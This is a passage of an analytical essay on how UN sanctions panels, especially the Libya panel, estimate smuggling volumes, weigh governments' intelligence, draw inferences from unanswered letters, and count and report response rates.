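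A shared telephone number is fairly weak evidence against a man who also works for two private ship registries, since he might only have handled the paperwork. Ownership is much stronger evidence, and the panel found that he was the sole shareholder of the company that owned another of the tankers, the Avax. The fees also support the link, but they too could come from an agent.

The panel's total of 1.125 million tons is the least secure part of the case. The panel gives no formula for this figure in its chapter on fuel or its annex on the harbour. If every listed ship had left fully loaded, the total would be about 1.53 million tons, so the panel presumably assumed that some were partly empty. A third of that maximum comes from eleven visits by one tanker, the Nobel, at 46,144 tons each. The Nobel needs twelve metres of water when full, and the harbour is nine to ten metres deep, so it cannot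 have loaded fully at the quay.

The list also shows the Nobel arriving on 4, 12 and 25 January 2024. The panel writes that large ships sometimes spent weeks in the harbour to load and that some tankers served as floating storage. The Nobel may have made three voyages that month, or it may have stayed in the harbour for part of it. The panel says it counted a new visit only if it judged that a ship had left and come back, but it doesn't explain how it judged this when the transponder was off. It made at least one mistake, listing the Mardi separately on 22 and 27 October 2023 but numbering both entries as the ship's second visit. At about a thousand tons a trip, the Mardi hardly affects the total, but a similar mistake with the Nobel would affect it much more.

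There are also errors in the other direction. The panel believes the true volume is probably higher, and Lloyd's List, a shipping news service, also concluded that there were more port calls than anyone had counted, because some ships avoid the usual patterns of deception. The case for large-scale smuggling is strong, but the tonnage could be wrong by several hundred thousand either way. At 2023 import prices, the diesel was worth about $1 billion. The Sentry, an investigative group, put Libya's losses from all fuel smuggling in 2022–2024 at about $20 billion, according to Alwasat, but that figure covers far more than one harbour. The trade continued after the panel's report. The panel's next report, which leaked to Middle East Eye, describes Haftar's forces as involved in coordinating overland smuggling through ports.

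### Intelligence from governments

Governments with spy satellites and naval patrols can see much that a panel cannot, and some share what they find. Katsu Furukawa, who served on the North Korea panel, told NK Pro that from about 2017 his successors relied too heavily on information from states they did not name. He said his own team had always checked such material against other sources. If a case depends on one government's word, China and Russia can dismiss it as an allegation, and the debate shifts from the facts to whether that government can be trusted. Furukawa said a panel's work "should not be about whether or not to believe", but about what it can verify.

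Other former members, answering the same question, doubted that better proof would have changed much. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt agreed that satellite images could be unclear and open to interpretation, but said that governments disputed them even when they were "crystal clear". She blamed the poor relations between Washington and Beijing. Everard remembered states denying plain evidence in the panel's earliest reports, well before the period Furukawa criticised. Neil Watts thought that when a couple of experts were reported as unable to corroborate something, it simply meant that the subject was politically sensitive or that those experts disagreed with the majority.

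They are probably right about China and Russia. Furukawa said that almost every government, including South Korea's, attacks a panel's work once its own citizens are involved. But a panel also writes for the other members of the Council and for the banks and insurers that decide whether to deal with a shipping company. Those readers may be open to persuasion, but they have little basis for judging evidence attributed to an unnamed state. Withholding the name also hides whether two governments have separate evidence or are passing on the same picture.

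The length of reports has also become a point of dispute. NK Pro reported that China led an effort to cut the North Korea panel's 2020 midterm report from 20,000 words to 8,000. A shorter report has less room for evidence, which gives critics more to object to. By then the dispute was largely about how much oil North Korea had imported through transfers at sea. As in Benghazi, a picture of two tankers side by side can prove that they met, but any figure for the volume transferred depends on what an analyst assumes about their tanks.

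A panel can use intelligence as a lead and then prove the finding with evidence of its own. The Libya panel did this with one of the Mardi's transfers. Operation Irini had watched the ship meet a bulk carrier on 29 July 2023 and told the panel. Commercial tracking data showed that the Mardi's transponder had been off for eleven days until 28 July, and a satellite image placed the ship in Benghazi on 23 July. Anyone with a subscription can check the tracking data. The panel describes the image only as confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the UN bought it or a government supplied it.

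## What silence proves

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya writes to airlines whose flights look suspicious, and some never reply. In its table of warning signs for aircraft, the panel lists operators that give "limited, inaccurate or no information" when asked, with the comment "Indicative of covert or illicit activity".

An adverse inference treats a party's failure to provide information as evidence against that party. Expert panels are especially tempted to draw one because they cannot order anyone to open their files and often get no reply. But Canada, Norway and Sweden each left a letter from the same panel unanswered in its 2024 reporting period, and their silence is weak evidence that they were smuggling arms to Benghazi.

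### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the panel suspects a cargo airline of flying weapons to Libya and asks for the papers of one flight. When no answer comes, the experts might reason as follows:

1. The airline has the papers, and they show what was on board.
2. Sending them would cost the airline very little and would clear it if the cargo was harmless.
3. The airline does not send them.
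4. So the papers probably show something damaging.

The conclusion that the papers are damaging does not directly show a breach of the embargo. The papers might reveal untaxed cigarettes, or a customer who paid extra for discretion. The panel needs other evidence to conclude that they would reveal weapons.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is a claim about how an innocent airline would behave. Investigators tend to know little about this because they spend most of their time on people they suspect.

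### Why an honest seller speaks up

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when others can infer something unfavorable from a party's silence. For example, suppose five sellers have goods worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. Buyers cannot tell the goods apart, but each seller can show a genuine certificate of quality at no cost.

If nobody shows a certificate, buyers offer the average, $3. The sellers with the $4 and $5 goods can get more by showing theirs. Buyers then know that the remaining goods are worth $1, $2 or $3, and offer $2 for them. Now the $3 seller shows his certificate too, the offer drops to $1.50, and the $2 seller does the same. Only the seller of the $1 good stays silent, so buyers know what he is selling. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked as well for airlines, a panel would hardly need the power to compel anyone, because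 all but the worst offenders would send in their papers.

Silence is weaker evidence when disclosure costs money. If a certificate costs $1.20, the two best sellers still buy one. But the $3 seller would be left with $1.80, less than the $2 that buyers offer for goods without a certificate, so he and the two sellers below him stay silent. Because his goods are ordinary, buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller has the worst goods. Similarly, a company that answers a panel may have to pay lawyers, upset a customer or risk seeing its prices in a UN document.

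Unravelling also stops if some sellers do not have the information. Suppose certificates are free again, but half the sellers at each level of quality have never had their goods tested, and buyers cannot tell which half. Goods without a certificate are then worth about $2.57 on average. Sellers who know that their goods are worth $1 or $2 can therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers whose goods were never tested. Similarly, if some airlines have honestly lost their records, an airline that shredded its own can be mistaken for one of them.

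The third weakness is that the reader may overlook silence. A buyer who doesn't notice the missing certificate will go on paying $3, and the sellers of bad goods will benefit. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple two-player game. The sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The receiver then had to act, with or without the information. The researchers also asked players what they believed, to compare the senders' expectations with what receivers did.

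Senders sensibly disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Panels, and the banks and insurers that read their reports, seldom get such feedback because they rarely learn what a silent company was hiding. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For a panel, that would mean telling readers what it asked for and whether an honest company could easily have provided it, since readers can learn very little from "did not respond" alone. However, a laboratory game cannot show how a shipping agent in Benghazi behaves, and its players had no prosecutors or militias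 to fear.

### How much silence adds

How much a company's silence should raise suspicion depends on how often violators and compliant companies fail to reply. Suppose a panel writes to 1,000 companies, of which 100 (10%) are breaking the sanctions, and 70 of those 100 do not reply. The table shows the result for different rates of silence among the 900 compliant companies.

| Compliant companies that stay silent | Silent violators | Silent compliant companies | Chance that a silent company is a violator |
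|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 810 | 8% |
| 70% | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| 50% | 70 | 450 | 13% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 2% | 70 | 18 | 80% |

A company's silence is informative only if compliant companies usually reply. If half of the compliant companies are silent, a failure to reply raises the chance of a violation from 10% to about 13%, an increase barely worth reporting. If only a tenth of them are silent, the chance rises to about 44%. Even then, a silent company is more likely to be compliant than in violation.

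The panel can do the same calculation with odds. Before the letter goes out, the odds of a violation are 1 to 9. If the company stays silent, the panel multiplies those odds by the rate of silence among violators divided by the rate among compliant companies. If 70% of violators and 10% of compliant companies stay silent, that ratio is 7, so the odds become 7 to 9, or 7 chances in 16. If 50% of compliant companies stay silent instead, the ratio is only 1.4.

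In the first row of the table, silence counts slightly in a company's favour. This could happen if violators hire lawyers to write polite denials while small honest firms throw the letter away. Haftar's forces, whom the panel has repeatedly found in breach of the arms embargo, answered all six of its letters in the period covered by the 2024 report.

These percentages are invented. Nobody can measure how often violators reply without first knowing who the violators are. But a panel can roughly estimate how often compliant companies reply by looking at companies it has no reason to suspect.

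A panel usually writes to a company because it already has some evidence, so the odds of a violation may start higher than 1 to 9. If they start even, silence raises the chance of a violation from 50% to 58% if the ratio is 1.4, and to 88% if it is 7. Much of that suspicion would come from the earlier evidence, such as a transponder switched off near Benghazi, and the panel should not attribute it to silence.

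The panel can also make silence stronger evidence of a violation by sending a reminder. Suppose the reminder reduces the share of compliant companies that stay silent from 50% to 10%, because most had forgotten to reply, but reduces the share of violators that stay silent only from 70% to 60%. A company that is still silent then has a 40% chance of being a violator, up from 13% after the first letter. A second letter costs very little, so this is probably the cheapest evidence a panel can get.

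### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the Saumarez and the Volage, struck mines in the channel between Corfu and Albania. Forty-four officers and men died. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same place, inside Albanian waters. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible.

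The judges never established who laid the mines. Albania had no navy, and Britain suspected that two ships from Yugoslavia, Albania's ally, had laid them. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships, but the court did not think this was enough to prove so grave a charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

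The court held that a state's control over its waters does not, by itself, prove that it knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof to it. But a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and replying that it knows nothing is not enough. It may also have to say, "up to a certain point", how it used its means of finding out. Because Britain could not go ashore to collect evidence, the court let it rely more freely on inferences, provided that they left "no room for reasonable doubt". In practice this came close to shifting the burden, since Albania's best way to defeat the inferences was to produce evidence of its own.

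Several of the inferences came from what Albania had not said or done. Albania watched the channel closely. In May 1946 its coastal commander had ordered his men to fire towards two British cruisers, and before the October explosions its lookouts had orders to report every movement. When the British swept the channel for mines in November, Albania sent the UN an angry telegram about the British ships but did not mention the mines. It did not protest against the minelaying in a second telegram two weeks later either. Albania notified nobody of the danger and held no inquiry, although Greece had appointed a commission at once.

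This silence is stronger evidence than an unanswered letter. The telegrams show that Albania had the staff and the will to complain about those waters, which rules out most of the innocent explanations. But Albania did not make the complaint that a government surprised to find someone else's minefield there would almost certainly have made.

The court still wanted physical evidence. Its experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested whether lookouts at a monastery on the shore could detect a small, blacked-out motor ship. Observers there could hear it at 1,800 metres and see it at up to about 1,900. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania's silence supported this finding but would hardly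 have met the court's standard alone.

Britain also withheld evidence. Albania claimed that the warships had violated its sovereignty, and according to an Admiralty paper in Britain's own pleadings, the ships had made the most of the chance to study Albanian defences at close range. The paper referred to a set of naval orders, which the court asked to see. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its agent said that the orders dealt only with what to do if someone fired from the shore. The court would not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actual conduct showed. By 14 votes to 2 it found that their October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty, though it held unanimously that the November minesweeping had.

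Albania had some reason to see a double standard in this. The usual defence is correct that navies keep their orders secret whether or not they are embarrassing, so a refusal reveals little about the contents. The judges also had the events themselves to go on. But the dispute was partly about the purpose of the voyage, and the orders were probably the best evidence of that, so the court might have tried harder to read them in confidence.

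### Canada's aircraft loans

Fifty years later, Canada also used secrecy as an excuse, but with less success. Brazil had complained that a Canadian export credit agency, the EDC, was subsidising sales of regional aircraft. For one sale, to the American company ASA Holdings, Brazil's evidence was two of ASA's published financial reports. The adjudicators asked Canada for the terms of the EDC's financing, and Canada refused.

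The case went to the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled in 1999 that Canada had been obliged to answer. The trade rules say that a member "should respond promptly and fully" to such requests. The Appellate Body interpreted "should" as a duty rather than advice, because otherwise any government could stop an inquiry by withholding information.

Canada's first excuse was that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if nobody rebuts it. The Appellate Body answered that accepting this would let Canada judge the strength of the case against itself. Canada's second excuse was that the rules for protecting business secrets were too weak. But Canada had proposed those rules, the adjudicators had made only one change, and Canada then asked for the same rules on appeal.

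The Appellate Body explained why Canada's refusal was suspicious. Nothing suggested that the information did not exist or was irrelevant to the dispute. Canada had never denied having it, and Brazil could not find it elsewhere. Together with the failure of Canada's excuses, these points cover most of the premises of the argument from silence. The WTO also quotes a qualification from an earlier tribunal that heard claims between the United States and Mexico: a tribunal may take account of a failure to produce evidence if the failure is "unexplained".

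The ruling also treats an adverse inference as a conclusion that the facts may reasonably support, not as a penalty for withholding information. The inference does not shift the burden of proof, so Brazil still had to prove its claim and could use Canada's refusal as one fact among others.

Even so, Canada won on this point. Brazil had to show that the financing conferred a "benefit", and the original adjudicators had declined to infer one. According to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government summary of the ruling, the Appellate Body found no legal error in this and agreed that Brazil had not made its case. This was hard on Brazil, which had no other way to learn the terms of the financing. But its claim depended on whether the EDC had lent more cheaply than a commercial bank, and Canada's refusal to disclose the terms could show at most that they were awkward for Canada.

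Trade adjudicators have rarely drawn inferences from a government's silence, but the threat that they might can still put pressure on it. In a later case brought by the United States, Turkey kept refusing to answer. Once the United States had made its basic case, Turkey had to choose between handing over incriminating data and letting the adjudicators assume what the data contained.

For some other subsidies, the treaty specifies what to do when a government fails to cooperate. The adjudicators may fill the gap with the best information available from elsewhere, and they should draw adverse inferences. Before doing either, they have to consider advice on whether the request was reasonable and how hard the government tried to answer it. This check is sensible because an investigator could otherwise request information a government cannot provide and then treat the failure as proof.

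American trade officials went too far in this direction, as Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada* reports. When they discovered an alleged subsidy that a foreign company had not disclosed, they accused the company of failing to cooperate and used "adverse facts available" to set a higher import duty. A WTO panel ruled against the practice in a dispute over Canadian paper. Leaving something out is different from refusing to answer a question about it, and a company may not have realised that officials would regard the programme as a subsidy.

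### How the Libya panel uses silence

The Libya panel has no rule like the WTO's, since the Security Council only "urges" states and companies to cooperate. The panel can still draw inferences from silence, because an inference is not a penalty. But a duty to answer affects what silence means. Where everyone has to reply, most innocent parties do, which puts them near the bottom of the table of probabilities. An airline with no duty to answer the panel may not bother to reply even if it is innocent, so its silence is weaker evidence.

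The panel's main safeguard is that it never relies on one sign alone. If half of compliant airlines ignore letters, silence raises the chance of a violation only from 10% to 13%. A second sign that is five times as common among violators as among compliant airlines would raise it to 44%, and a third like it would raise it to 80%.

Counting signs together works only if they are independent, and some of those in the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's aircraft table are not. One entry is a failure to supply flight papers such as the technical logbook, and the next is an operator's failure to answer requests for information. An airline that ignored a single letter asking for its logbook could therefore show both signs, and the panel would be counting the same silence twice if it treated them as separate.

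The second of these entries also treats an inaccurate reply like a missing one. Inaccurate and missing replies should have separate entries, because an airline that sends a false manifest has tried to deceive the panel, while one that sends nothing may have lost the email. The panel's table for ships has no separate entry for an owner who fails to answer. It does count a flag state's refusal to allow an inspection, which is better evidence than silence because the state has received the request and rejected it.

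An airline's silence is still worth taking seriously. Any lawful cargo flight produces a flight plan and a weight and balance report, so the airline can hardly claim it never had them. Both documents are short and routine, and an honest operator should be able to find them in an afternoon. A ministry has a much better excuse for not answering a broad question about five years of dealings with Libya.

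The panel's rule for human rights cases, by contrast, lets it report missing information to the committee. The rule treats silence as a failure to cooperate, not as proof that the party committed the abuse. This is the better approach, because the committee can then ask a government why it has not answered. But the panel alone decides whether to report, and the rule does not specify how long it should wait or whether it should send a reminder first.

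The panel is also more careful in practice than its aircraft table suggests. It relied on photographs in the Inkas case and on witnesses against the electricity company's chairman, so it did not need to treat either company's silence as evidence.

### Innocent reasons for not answering

The most ordinary reason for silence is that the panel's letter never arrived. A panel can check this by asking for an acknowledgement of receipt and by trying a second route, such as a telephone call or a message through the country's mission in New York. If the address turns out to be false, as it did for the Mumbai office of the company that owned the tanker Mardi, the panel can treat the false address as evidence, but not the company's failure to answer a letter sent there.

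Some recipients lack the staff to reply. The panel sent 25 letters to Libya in less than a year, and a ministry in Tripoli has more urgent work than searching old customs files for foreign experts. The best test is to ask an easier question. A panel that wanted five years of records can ask for one document from one day, or just whether a flight took place. A company short of staff can usually manage that. If it still does not reply, the panel should check whether it answered other letters at the time. If the company replied promptly about four flights but ignored the question about a fifth, a lack of staff does not explain its silence.

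Secrecy laws are harder to deal with because they bind the innocent and the guilty alike. Banks and law firms have to protect their clients' information. The Libya panel wrote to several law firms. One of them, Squire Patton Boggs, had not answered a letter by the end of one mandate but replied to a letter under the next. A panel can ask the recipient which law prevents an answer, then find out whether the customer or the government could waive it. It can also offer to keep the document confidential. If the recipient turns down an arrangement it proposed itself, as Canada did, its excuse becomes much less believable.

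A company facing a lawsuit or a criminal investigation may keep quiet because its lawyers have told it to. Anything it sends to the panel could appear in a public report and help its opponents, even if it did nothing wrong. Court records will usually show whether such a case exists and whether it began before the panel's letter arrived. The panel can also ask again after the case ends, if the panel still exists. In a country run by armed groups, people may also be too afraid to answer or to explain in writing why they won't.

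These checks work best if the panel records separately whether the recipient received the letter, whether it gave a reason, and whether the reason held up under a simple test. A refusal without a reason from someone who plainly has the document is fairly good evidence, and so is an excuse that no longer holds once the panel offers a way round it. An unanswered email to a general address provides almost no evidence.

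If a panel announces that it will treat silence as evidence, it will probably get more replies, but some will come from violators who have learned to reply. Suppose the share of violators who stay silent falls from 70% to 20%, and the share of compliant companies who do falls from 50% to 2%. A silent company then has a 53% chance of being a violator. But a company that replies still has an 8% chance, only slightly below the 10% chance it had before the panel asked, and the panel now has far more replies to check.

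## How response rates are counted and what they show

Between 16 November 2023 and 31 October 2024, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya sent governments 126 letters that called for a reply and received 50 replies, a response rate of 40%. Companies answered 24 of 43 letters, or 56%. An annex to the panel's 2024 report lists the counts for each government and company but does not give percentages.

A response rate is the number of replies a body receives divided by the number of requests that called for a reply, over a stated period. Before calculating it, someone has to decide which letters count as requests that call for a reply and what counts as a reply.

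### Which letters the Libya panel counts

When it calculates its response rate, the panel leaves out its letters to the sanctions committee and the committee's chair, its requests for visits and visas, and any other letter to a government that does not require a response. It is right to leave out the committee letters, which mostly pass on news. The panel sent the committee 17 updates or analyses in the fifteen months that the 2024 report covers. If it had counted them as unanswered, its rate for governments over those months would have been 37% instead of 41%.

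Excluding visa requests is harder to defend, because they do call for an answer and a panel cannot inspect anything in a country it cannot enter. The tables also leave out individuals, so Al-Kikli, the commander who replied to the panel's accusations on WhatsApp, does not appear in them.

The panel's cut-off of 24 October 2024, plus a week's grace, prevents a letter sent in mid-October from being counted as ignored before the recipient has had time to read it. But because the count closes on the same day for every letter, some recipients get much more time after their deadline than others. A government asked to reply by 1 February could apparently answer nine months late and still count as having replied, while one asked to reply by 24 October had seven extra days.

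The annex also contains a small discrepancy. The panel reports 50 replies from governments and 75 letters still awaiting one, which makes 125 letters, not 126. The missing letter went to Malta, which received two and answered one but has a zero in the "awaiting" column. Either the panel forgot to mark the other letter as outstanding, or it did not expect an answer and should have excluded the letter under its own rule. The response rate rounds to 40% with either total.

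The other inconsistency could matter more. The panel's table headings for companies and regional organisations give a period ending on 12 May 2024, but the notes under the same tables give an end date of 31 October. The headings are probably left over from an earlier draft. If they were correct, the company figures would cover about six months and could not be fairly compared with eleven and a half months of letters to governments.

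### The same letters counted in different ways

Even with the panel's rules unchanged, the same letters give quite different rates.

| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to governments that got a reply | 50 of 126 | 40% |
| Governments that answered at least one letter | 23 of 45 | 51% |
| Governments that answered every letter | 14 of 45 | 31% |
| Average of the 45 governments' own rates | n/a | 38% |
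| Letters to governments, companies and other organisations combined | 81 of 177 | 46% |

A panel that wants to know how much of its mail gets an answer should count letters. Counting governments that sent at least one reply shows how widely governments cooperate, but the more letters a government gets, the easier it is to pass that test. If each letter independently has a 40% chance of an answer, a government that receives one letter has a 40% chance of passing, while one that receives five has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). Türkiye passes with five replies to fifteen letters, while Ireland fails because it did not answer the only letter it got.

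Calculating the response rate per letter gives a few governments a large influence on the result. Of the 45 governments, 25 received a single letter, while Libya received 25 and Türkiye 15. Libya answered 11 of its letters. The rate for all governments would have been 51% if Libya had answered every letter and 31% if it had answered none. Libya and Türkiye together answered 16 of their 40 letters, though, so leaving them out hardly changes the overall rate.

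One bank has a bigger effect on the companies' response rate. The panel lists Arab Banking Corporation, with two letters, separately from Bank ABC, with three. Bank ABC is Arab Banking Corporation's trading name, so these are probably the same bank or two parts of it. It answered all five letters, and excluding both entries lowers the companies' rate from 56% to 50%.

### Why a response rate is not a compliance rate

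A compliance rate would be the share of those bound by the sanctions who obey them. The arms embargo on Libya binds every UN member state, but the panel wrote to only 45, which it chose because it thought they had relevant information. The share of those states that replied does not measure how many obeyed the embargo.

Russia answered all five letters the panel sent it. The United States answered none of its five, the lowest response rate among the permanent members of the Security Council. These rates do not measure compliance, because they count replies regardless of content. The panel does not publish the replies with the tables, so a reader cannot tell whether Russia's contained shipping records or denials.

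The United States had not answered two letters from the preceding four months either. Yet the UN Panel of Experts on Libya lists the State Department, the Treasury and the American mission to the UN among the offices it consulted for the same report. Some American officials may have answered the panel's questions orally. Of the 22 governments that did not answer any letter between November 2023 and October 2024, nine are on the list of governments consulted, including France, Greece, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. Unlike a meeting, a written answer gives the panel something it can quote and hold a government to. But a table that gives these nine the same zero as Jordan, which ignored four letters and is not on the list, does not show that the panel consulted them.

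Haftar's forces, the LAAF, answered all six letters they received, the highest response rate among recipients of more than five. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya later found in its final report, *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (2026), that both the LAAF and the government in Tripoli had adopted smuggling as a strategy for buying weapons.

According to Lester, that report found five member states in breach of the arms embargo: Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye. In the year the panel wrote to 45 governments, Egypt, Italy and Türkiye had answered 7 of 23 letters, or 30%, while the other 42 governments had answered 42% of theirs. The panel had sent no letters to Belarus or Pakistan, so the tables gave no reason to suspect either of them, even if the lower rate for the other three may look like a warning.

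Governments that answer few letters can still help to enforce an embargo, and intercepting an arms shipment helps more than replying promptly. Italy answered one letter in six and Spain one in five, but according to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, both intercepted attempted arms transfers by a network of shell companies, Italy in 2024 and Spain in 2025.

### Partial replies and hard questions

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya records replies in a single column of its tables, regardless of their content. A few months before the period the tables cover, Haftar's forces gave the panel 3,089 files in 832 folders, totalling 307 gigabytes. The panel found that almost everything was already public and that none of it provided new evidence. Reviewing the files in April 2023 used up the panel's translation and interpretation budget for the year. In a table of replies, a delivery like this counts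 the same as a one-page letter naming the buyer of a shipment, even though it left the panel worse off than no reply would have.

Counting the questions answered instead of the letters answered gives a better, though imperfect, measure of how much a panel has learned. Suppose a panel sends ten letters with five questions each. Six recipients reply, and each answers two questions. The response rate is 60% by letter but only 24% by question, since the panel has answers to 12 of its 50 questions. However, a panel can raise the rate by question by adding trivial questions, such as asking a company to confirm its address.

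A response rate can also change because the questions get harder or easier, even if the ministry's behaviour stays the same. For example, a ministry might answer 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If a panel asks ten of each, it gets eight easy answers and two hard ones, a rate of 50%. If it asks five easy questions and fifteen hard ones the next year, it gets four and three, and the rate falls to 35%. The panel may complain that the ministry has become less cooperative, although the rate fell only because the panel asked more hard questions.

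This makes recipients in the Libya tables hard to compare. Six of the companies, judging by their names, work in aviation, and they answered all nine of their letters. Four others build boats or ships, and only one of them, ASIS Boats, replied. The boatbuilders may have more to hide in Libya, or they may have been asked more sensitive questions. Flightradar24, one of the aviation companies, tracks flights and can look one up without embarrassing itself, while a shipyard may have to discuss a customer. The numbers are tiny and the panel doesn't print its questions, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

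If a panel were judged by its response rate, it would have good reason to send letters that are easy to answer, and governments would have a similar reason to send quick replies with little information. Both practices could raise the rate while the panel learned less.

### Late replies and lost letters

After the panel published its findings on oil smuggling in 2026, Libya's National Oil Corporation complained that it had not had enough time to review some of the technical and financial information before it went into the report, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *مؤسسة النفط الليبية ترد على تقرير مجلس الأمن الدولي*. It also objected that the panel had not sufficiently explained its verification standards, and it promised a detailed reply.

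The corporation has an interest in casting doubt on a report that describes it as unable to protect Libya's oil. Still, its complaint about time would be easy to test if the panel published the date of each letter and the deadline for a reply. How much time is reasonable depends on the request, since three weeks is generous for checking one invoice but not for checking two years of exports.

In its 2023 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya concluded, after talking to ministries in Tripoli, that important letters to Libya's mission in New York had never reached the responsible authorities. They included letters essential to the arms embargo and a request for help with a visit. A response rate that includes such letters partly measures how well Libya's government passes on its mail. The government is still responsible for its own mission, so the panel should not simply drop these letters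 from the denominator.

In 2024 the panel reported better cooperation with Libya's foreign ministry, which arranged meetings promptly. The panel met 24 government bodies, some for the first time in four years, but Libya answered only 44% of its letters that year. The meetings may have replaced some written answers, or the ministry may have been better at arranging appointments than at getting records from other departments.

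### Changes over time

The 2024 report contains tables for two successive mandates. In the four months from 13 July to 15 November 2023, governments answered 11 of 22 letters, or 50%. From then until October 2024, they answered 40%. The mix of governments changed, but the rate also fell among the ten that received letters in both periods, from 41% to 30%.

This is weak evidence of a decline. If the true chance of a reply had been 41% throughout, a batch of 22 letters would still get 11 or more replies about one time in four. The calculation assumes that each letter is answered or ignored independently. But one official in one ministry may deal with all of a country's letters, so the evidence is even weaker than the calculation suggests. The panel gives no closing date for replies to the older letters, so governments may have had up to a year longer to answer them.

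A comparison with the panel on North Korea is only slightly more informative. Kapoor's figure for 2016 is about 40% of requests unanswered, so about 60% had been answered, compared with 40% for the Libya panel. The size of this gap depends on whether the two panels left out the same kinds of letters and waited equally long for replies. The two investigations also asked about different things.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya leaves visa requests out of its response rates, but its record of them is longer. The panel began reporting trouble with these requests in 2022, and readers can work out from its later reports how long the Libyan authorities took to handle them.

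| Report | What the panel needed | What Libya did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Renewal of visas that ran out at the end of January 2022 | Did not renew them, so the panel cancelled a visit in March |
| 2023 | A new visa | Issued one for three months on 17 November 2022, after nine months of reminders |
| 2023 | Another visa, requested on 17 March 2023 | Issued it on 10 July, too late for a visit before the report |
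| 2024 | Visas for the mandate that began in November 2023 | Issued six-month, multiple-entry visas once, and the panel made two trips |
| 2026 | Visas, requested on 4 April 2025 | Issued them for three months on 7 October, after a second request on 22 August |

Libya eventually issued a visa in each of the last four cases, so an ordinary response rate for them would be 100%. But the panel waited 115 days for the visa of July 2023 and 186 days for those of October 2025, and the first of these arrived a week before the period covered by its report ended. A reader can therefore learn more from the date of a reply than from the fact that one came. The dates also show that the panel let 140 days pass in 2025 before it repeated its request, and that Libya granted the visas 46 days later. One case cannot prove that the reminder worked, but the panel would have risked little by sending it in May.

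### A response log that another body could use

Most of these problems come from publishing totals without the letters they count. A monitoring body could avoid them by keeping a log and adding a row for each request when it sends the letter.

| Field | What the body records |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Name, and whether it is a government, company, armed group or individual |
| Purpose | A request for facts, a request for access, or an opportunity to reply to a finding |
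| Delivery | The date and route, and whether the responsible office confirmed receipt |
| Deadline | The date by which the body asked for an answer, and any extension |
| Questions | How many there are, and how hard each one is |
| Reminders | The date of each |
| Outcome | No reply, acknowledgement only, refusal, partial answer or full answer, with the date |
| Other contact | Any meeting or call in which the recipient answered a question |
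| Check | Whether other evidence confirmed the answer, contradicted it, or could not settle it |

The body should grade each question's difficulty before it sends the letter, so that it cannot decide afterwards that an unanswered question was easy. Three grades are probably enough. An easy question asks for something the recipient already has, such as a single document, or for a yes-or-no answer. A medium question requires the recipient to search its own records, and a hard one requires it to investigate or to get information from somebody else.

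A reminder belongs in the same row as the original request. If reminders had their own rows, a company that ignored one question and two reminders would appear to have ignored three questions. The Libyan visa request of 2025 would have one row, which would record an access request sent on 4 April, repeated on 22 August and answered in full on 7 October, 186 days after the first letter.

From these rows the body can calculate several figures and publish each with the numbers it comes from:

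- the share of requests that received a full or partial answer by the deadline
- the share that received one within 90 days of sending
- the share of questions answered, separately for each grade of difficulty
- the median wait for an answer, meaning the wait that half of the answers took no longer than
- the number of recipients that answered everything, something or nothing

An acknowledgement of receipt should not count as an answer in any response rate. Refusals should be counted separately, because a government that explains why it will not send a document has told the monitoring body more than one that does not reply.

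The 90-day limit is arbitrary, but it gives every recipient the same time. If a letter is less than 90 days old when the body finishes its report, the body lists it as pending and records the outcome in the next report. It can also update old rows when late answers arrive. Both require the body to last long enough. The Security Council has extended the Libya panel's mandate until August 2027, according to *Security Council extends sanctions regime on Libya until August 2027* (2026), published by the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL). The panel could therefore carry its unanswered letters forward.

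Some bodies outside the sanctions system publish the replies they receive as well as counts. The UN's special procedures, independent human rights experts who write to governments about alleged abuses, put their letters online with the replies. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation, invites companies to respond to allegations and posts their responses. Readers can judge whether a reply deals with the question. Both bodies mostly write to those accused of wrongdoing, so their response rates would not be directly comparable with those of a panel that also writes to bystanders such as Flightradar24.

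A sanctions panel cannot always go that far. The Libya panel leaves individuals and some organisations off its list of contacts to protect its sources, and publishing a letter to a port official could get the official arrested. The panel could keep such rows confidential and publish only their number, so that readers know how much the rates leave out. The questions it sent to governments and large companies are less risky to publish, and it could do so once the investigation is over.

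A more serious objection is that grading an answer as full or partial takes judgement, and a government that dislikes a panel will say that the panel marked it down out of bias. To reduce this problem, the panel can have a second expert grade the replies without seeing the first expert's marks, and show each recipient its own row of the table before publication. A recipient that disagrees can then point to the sentence in its letter that answers the question. This adds little work for a body that sends fewer than 200 letters a year, since somebody has to read the replies anyway.

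## How voluntary disclosure schemes get answers

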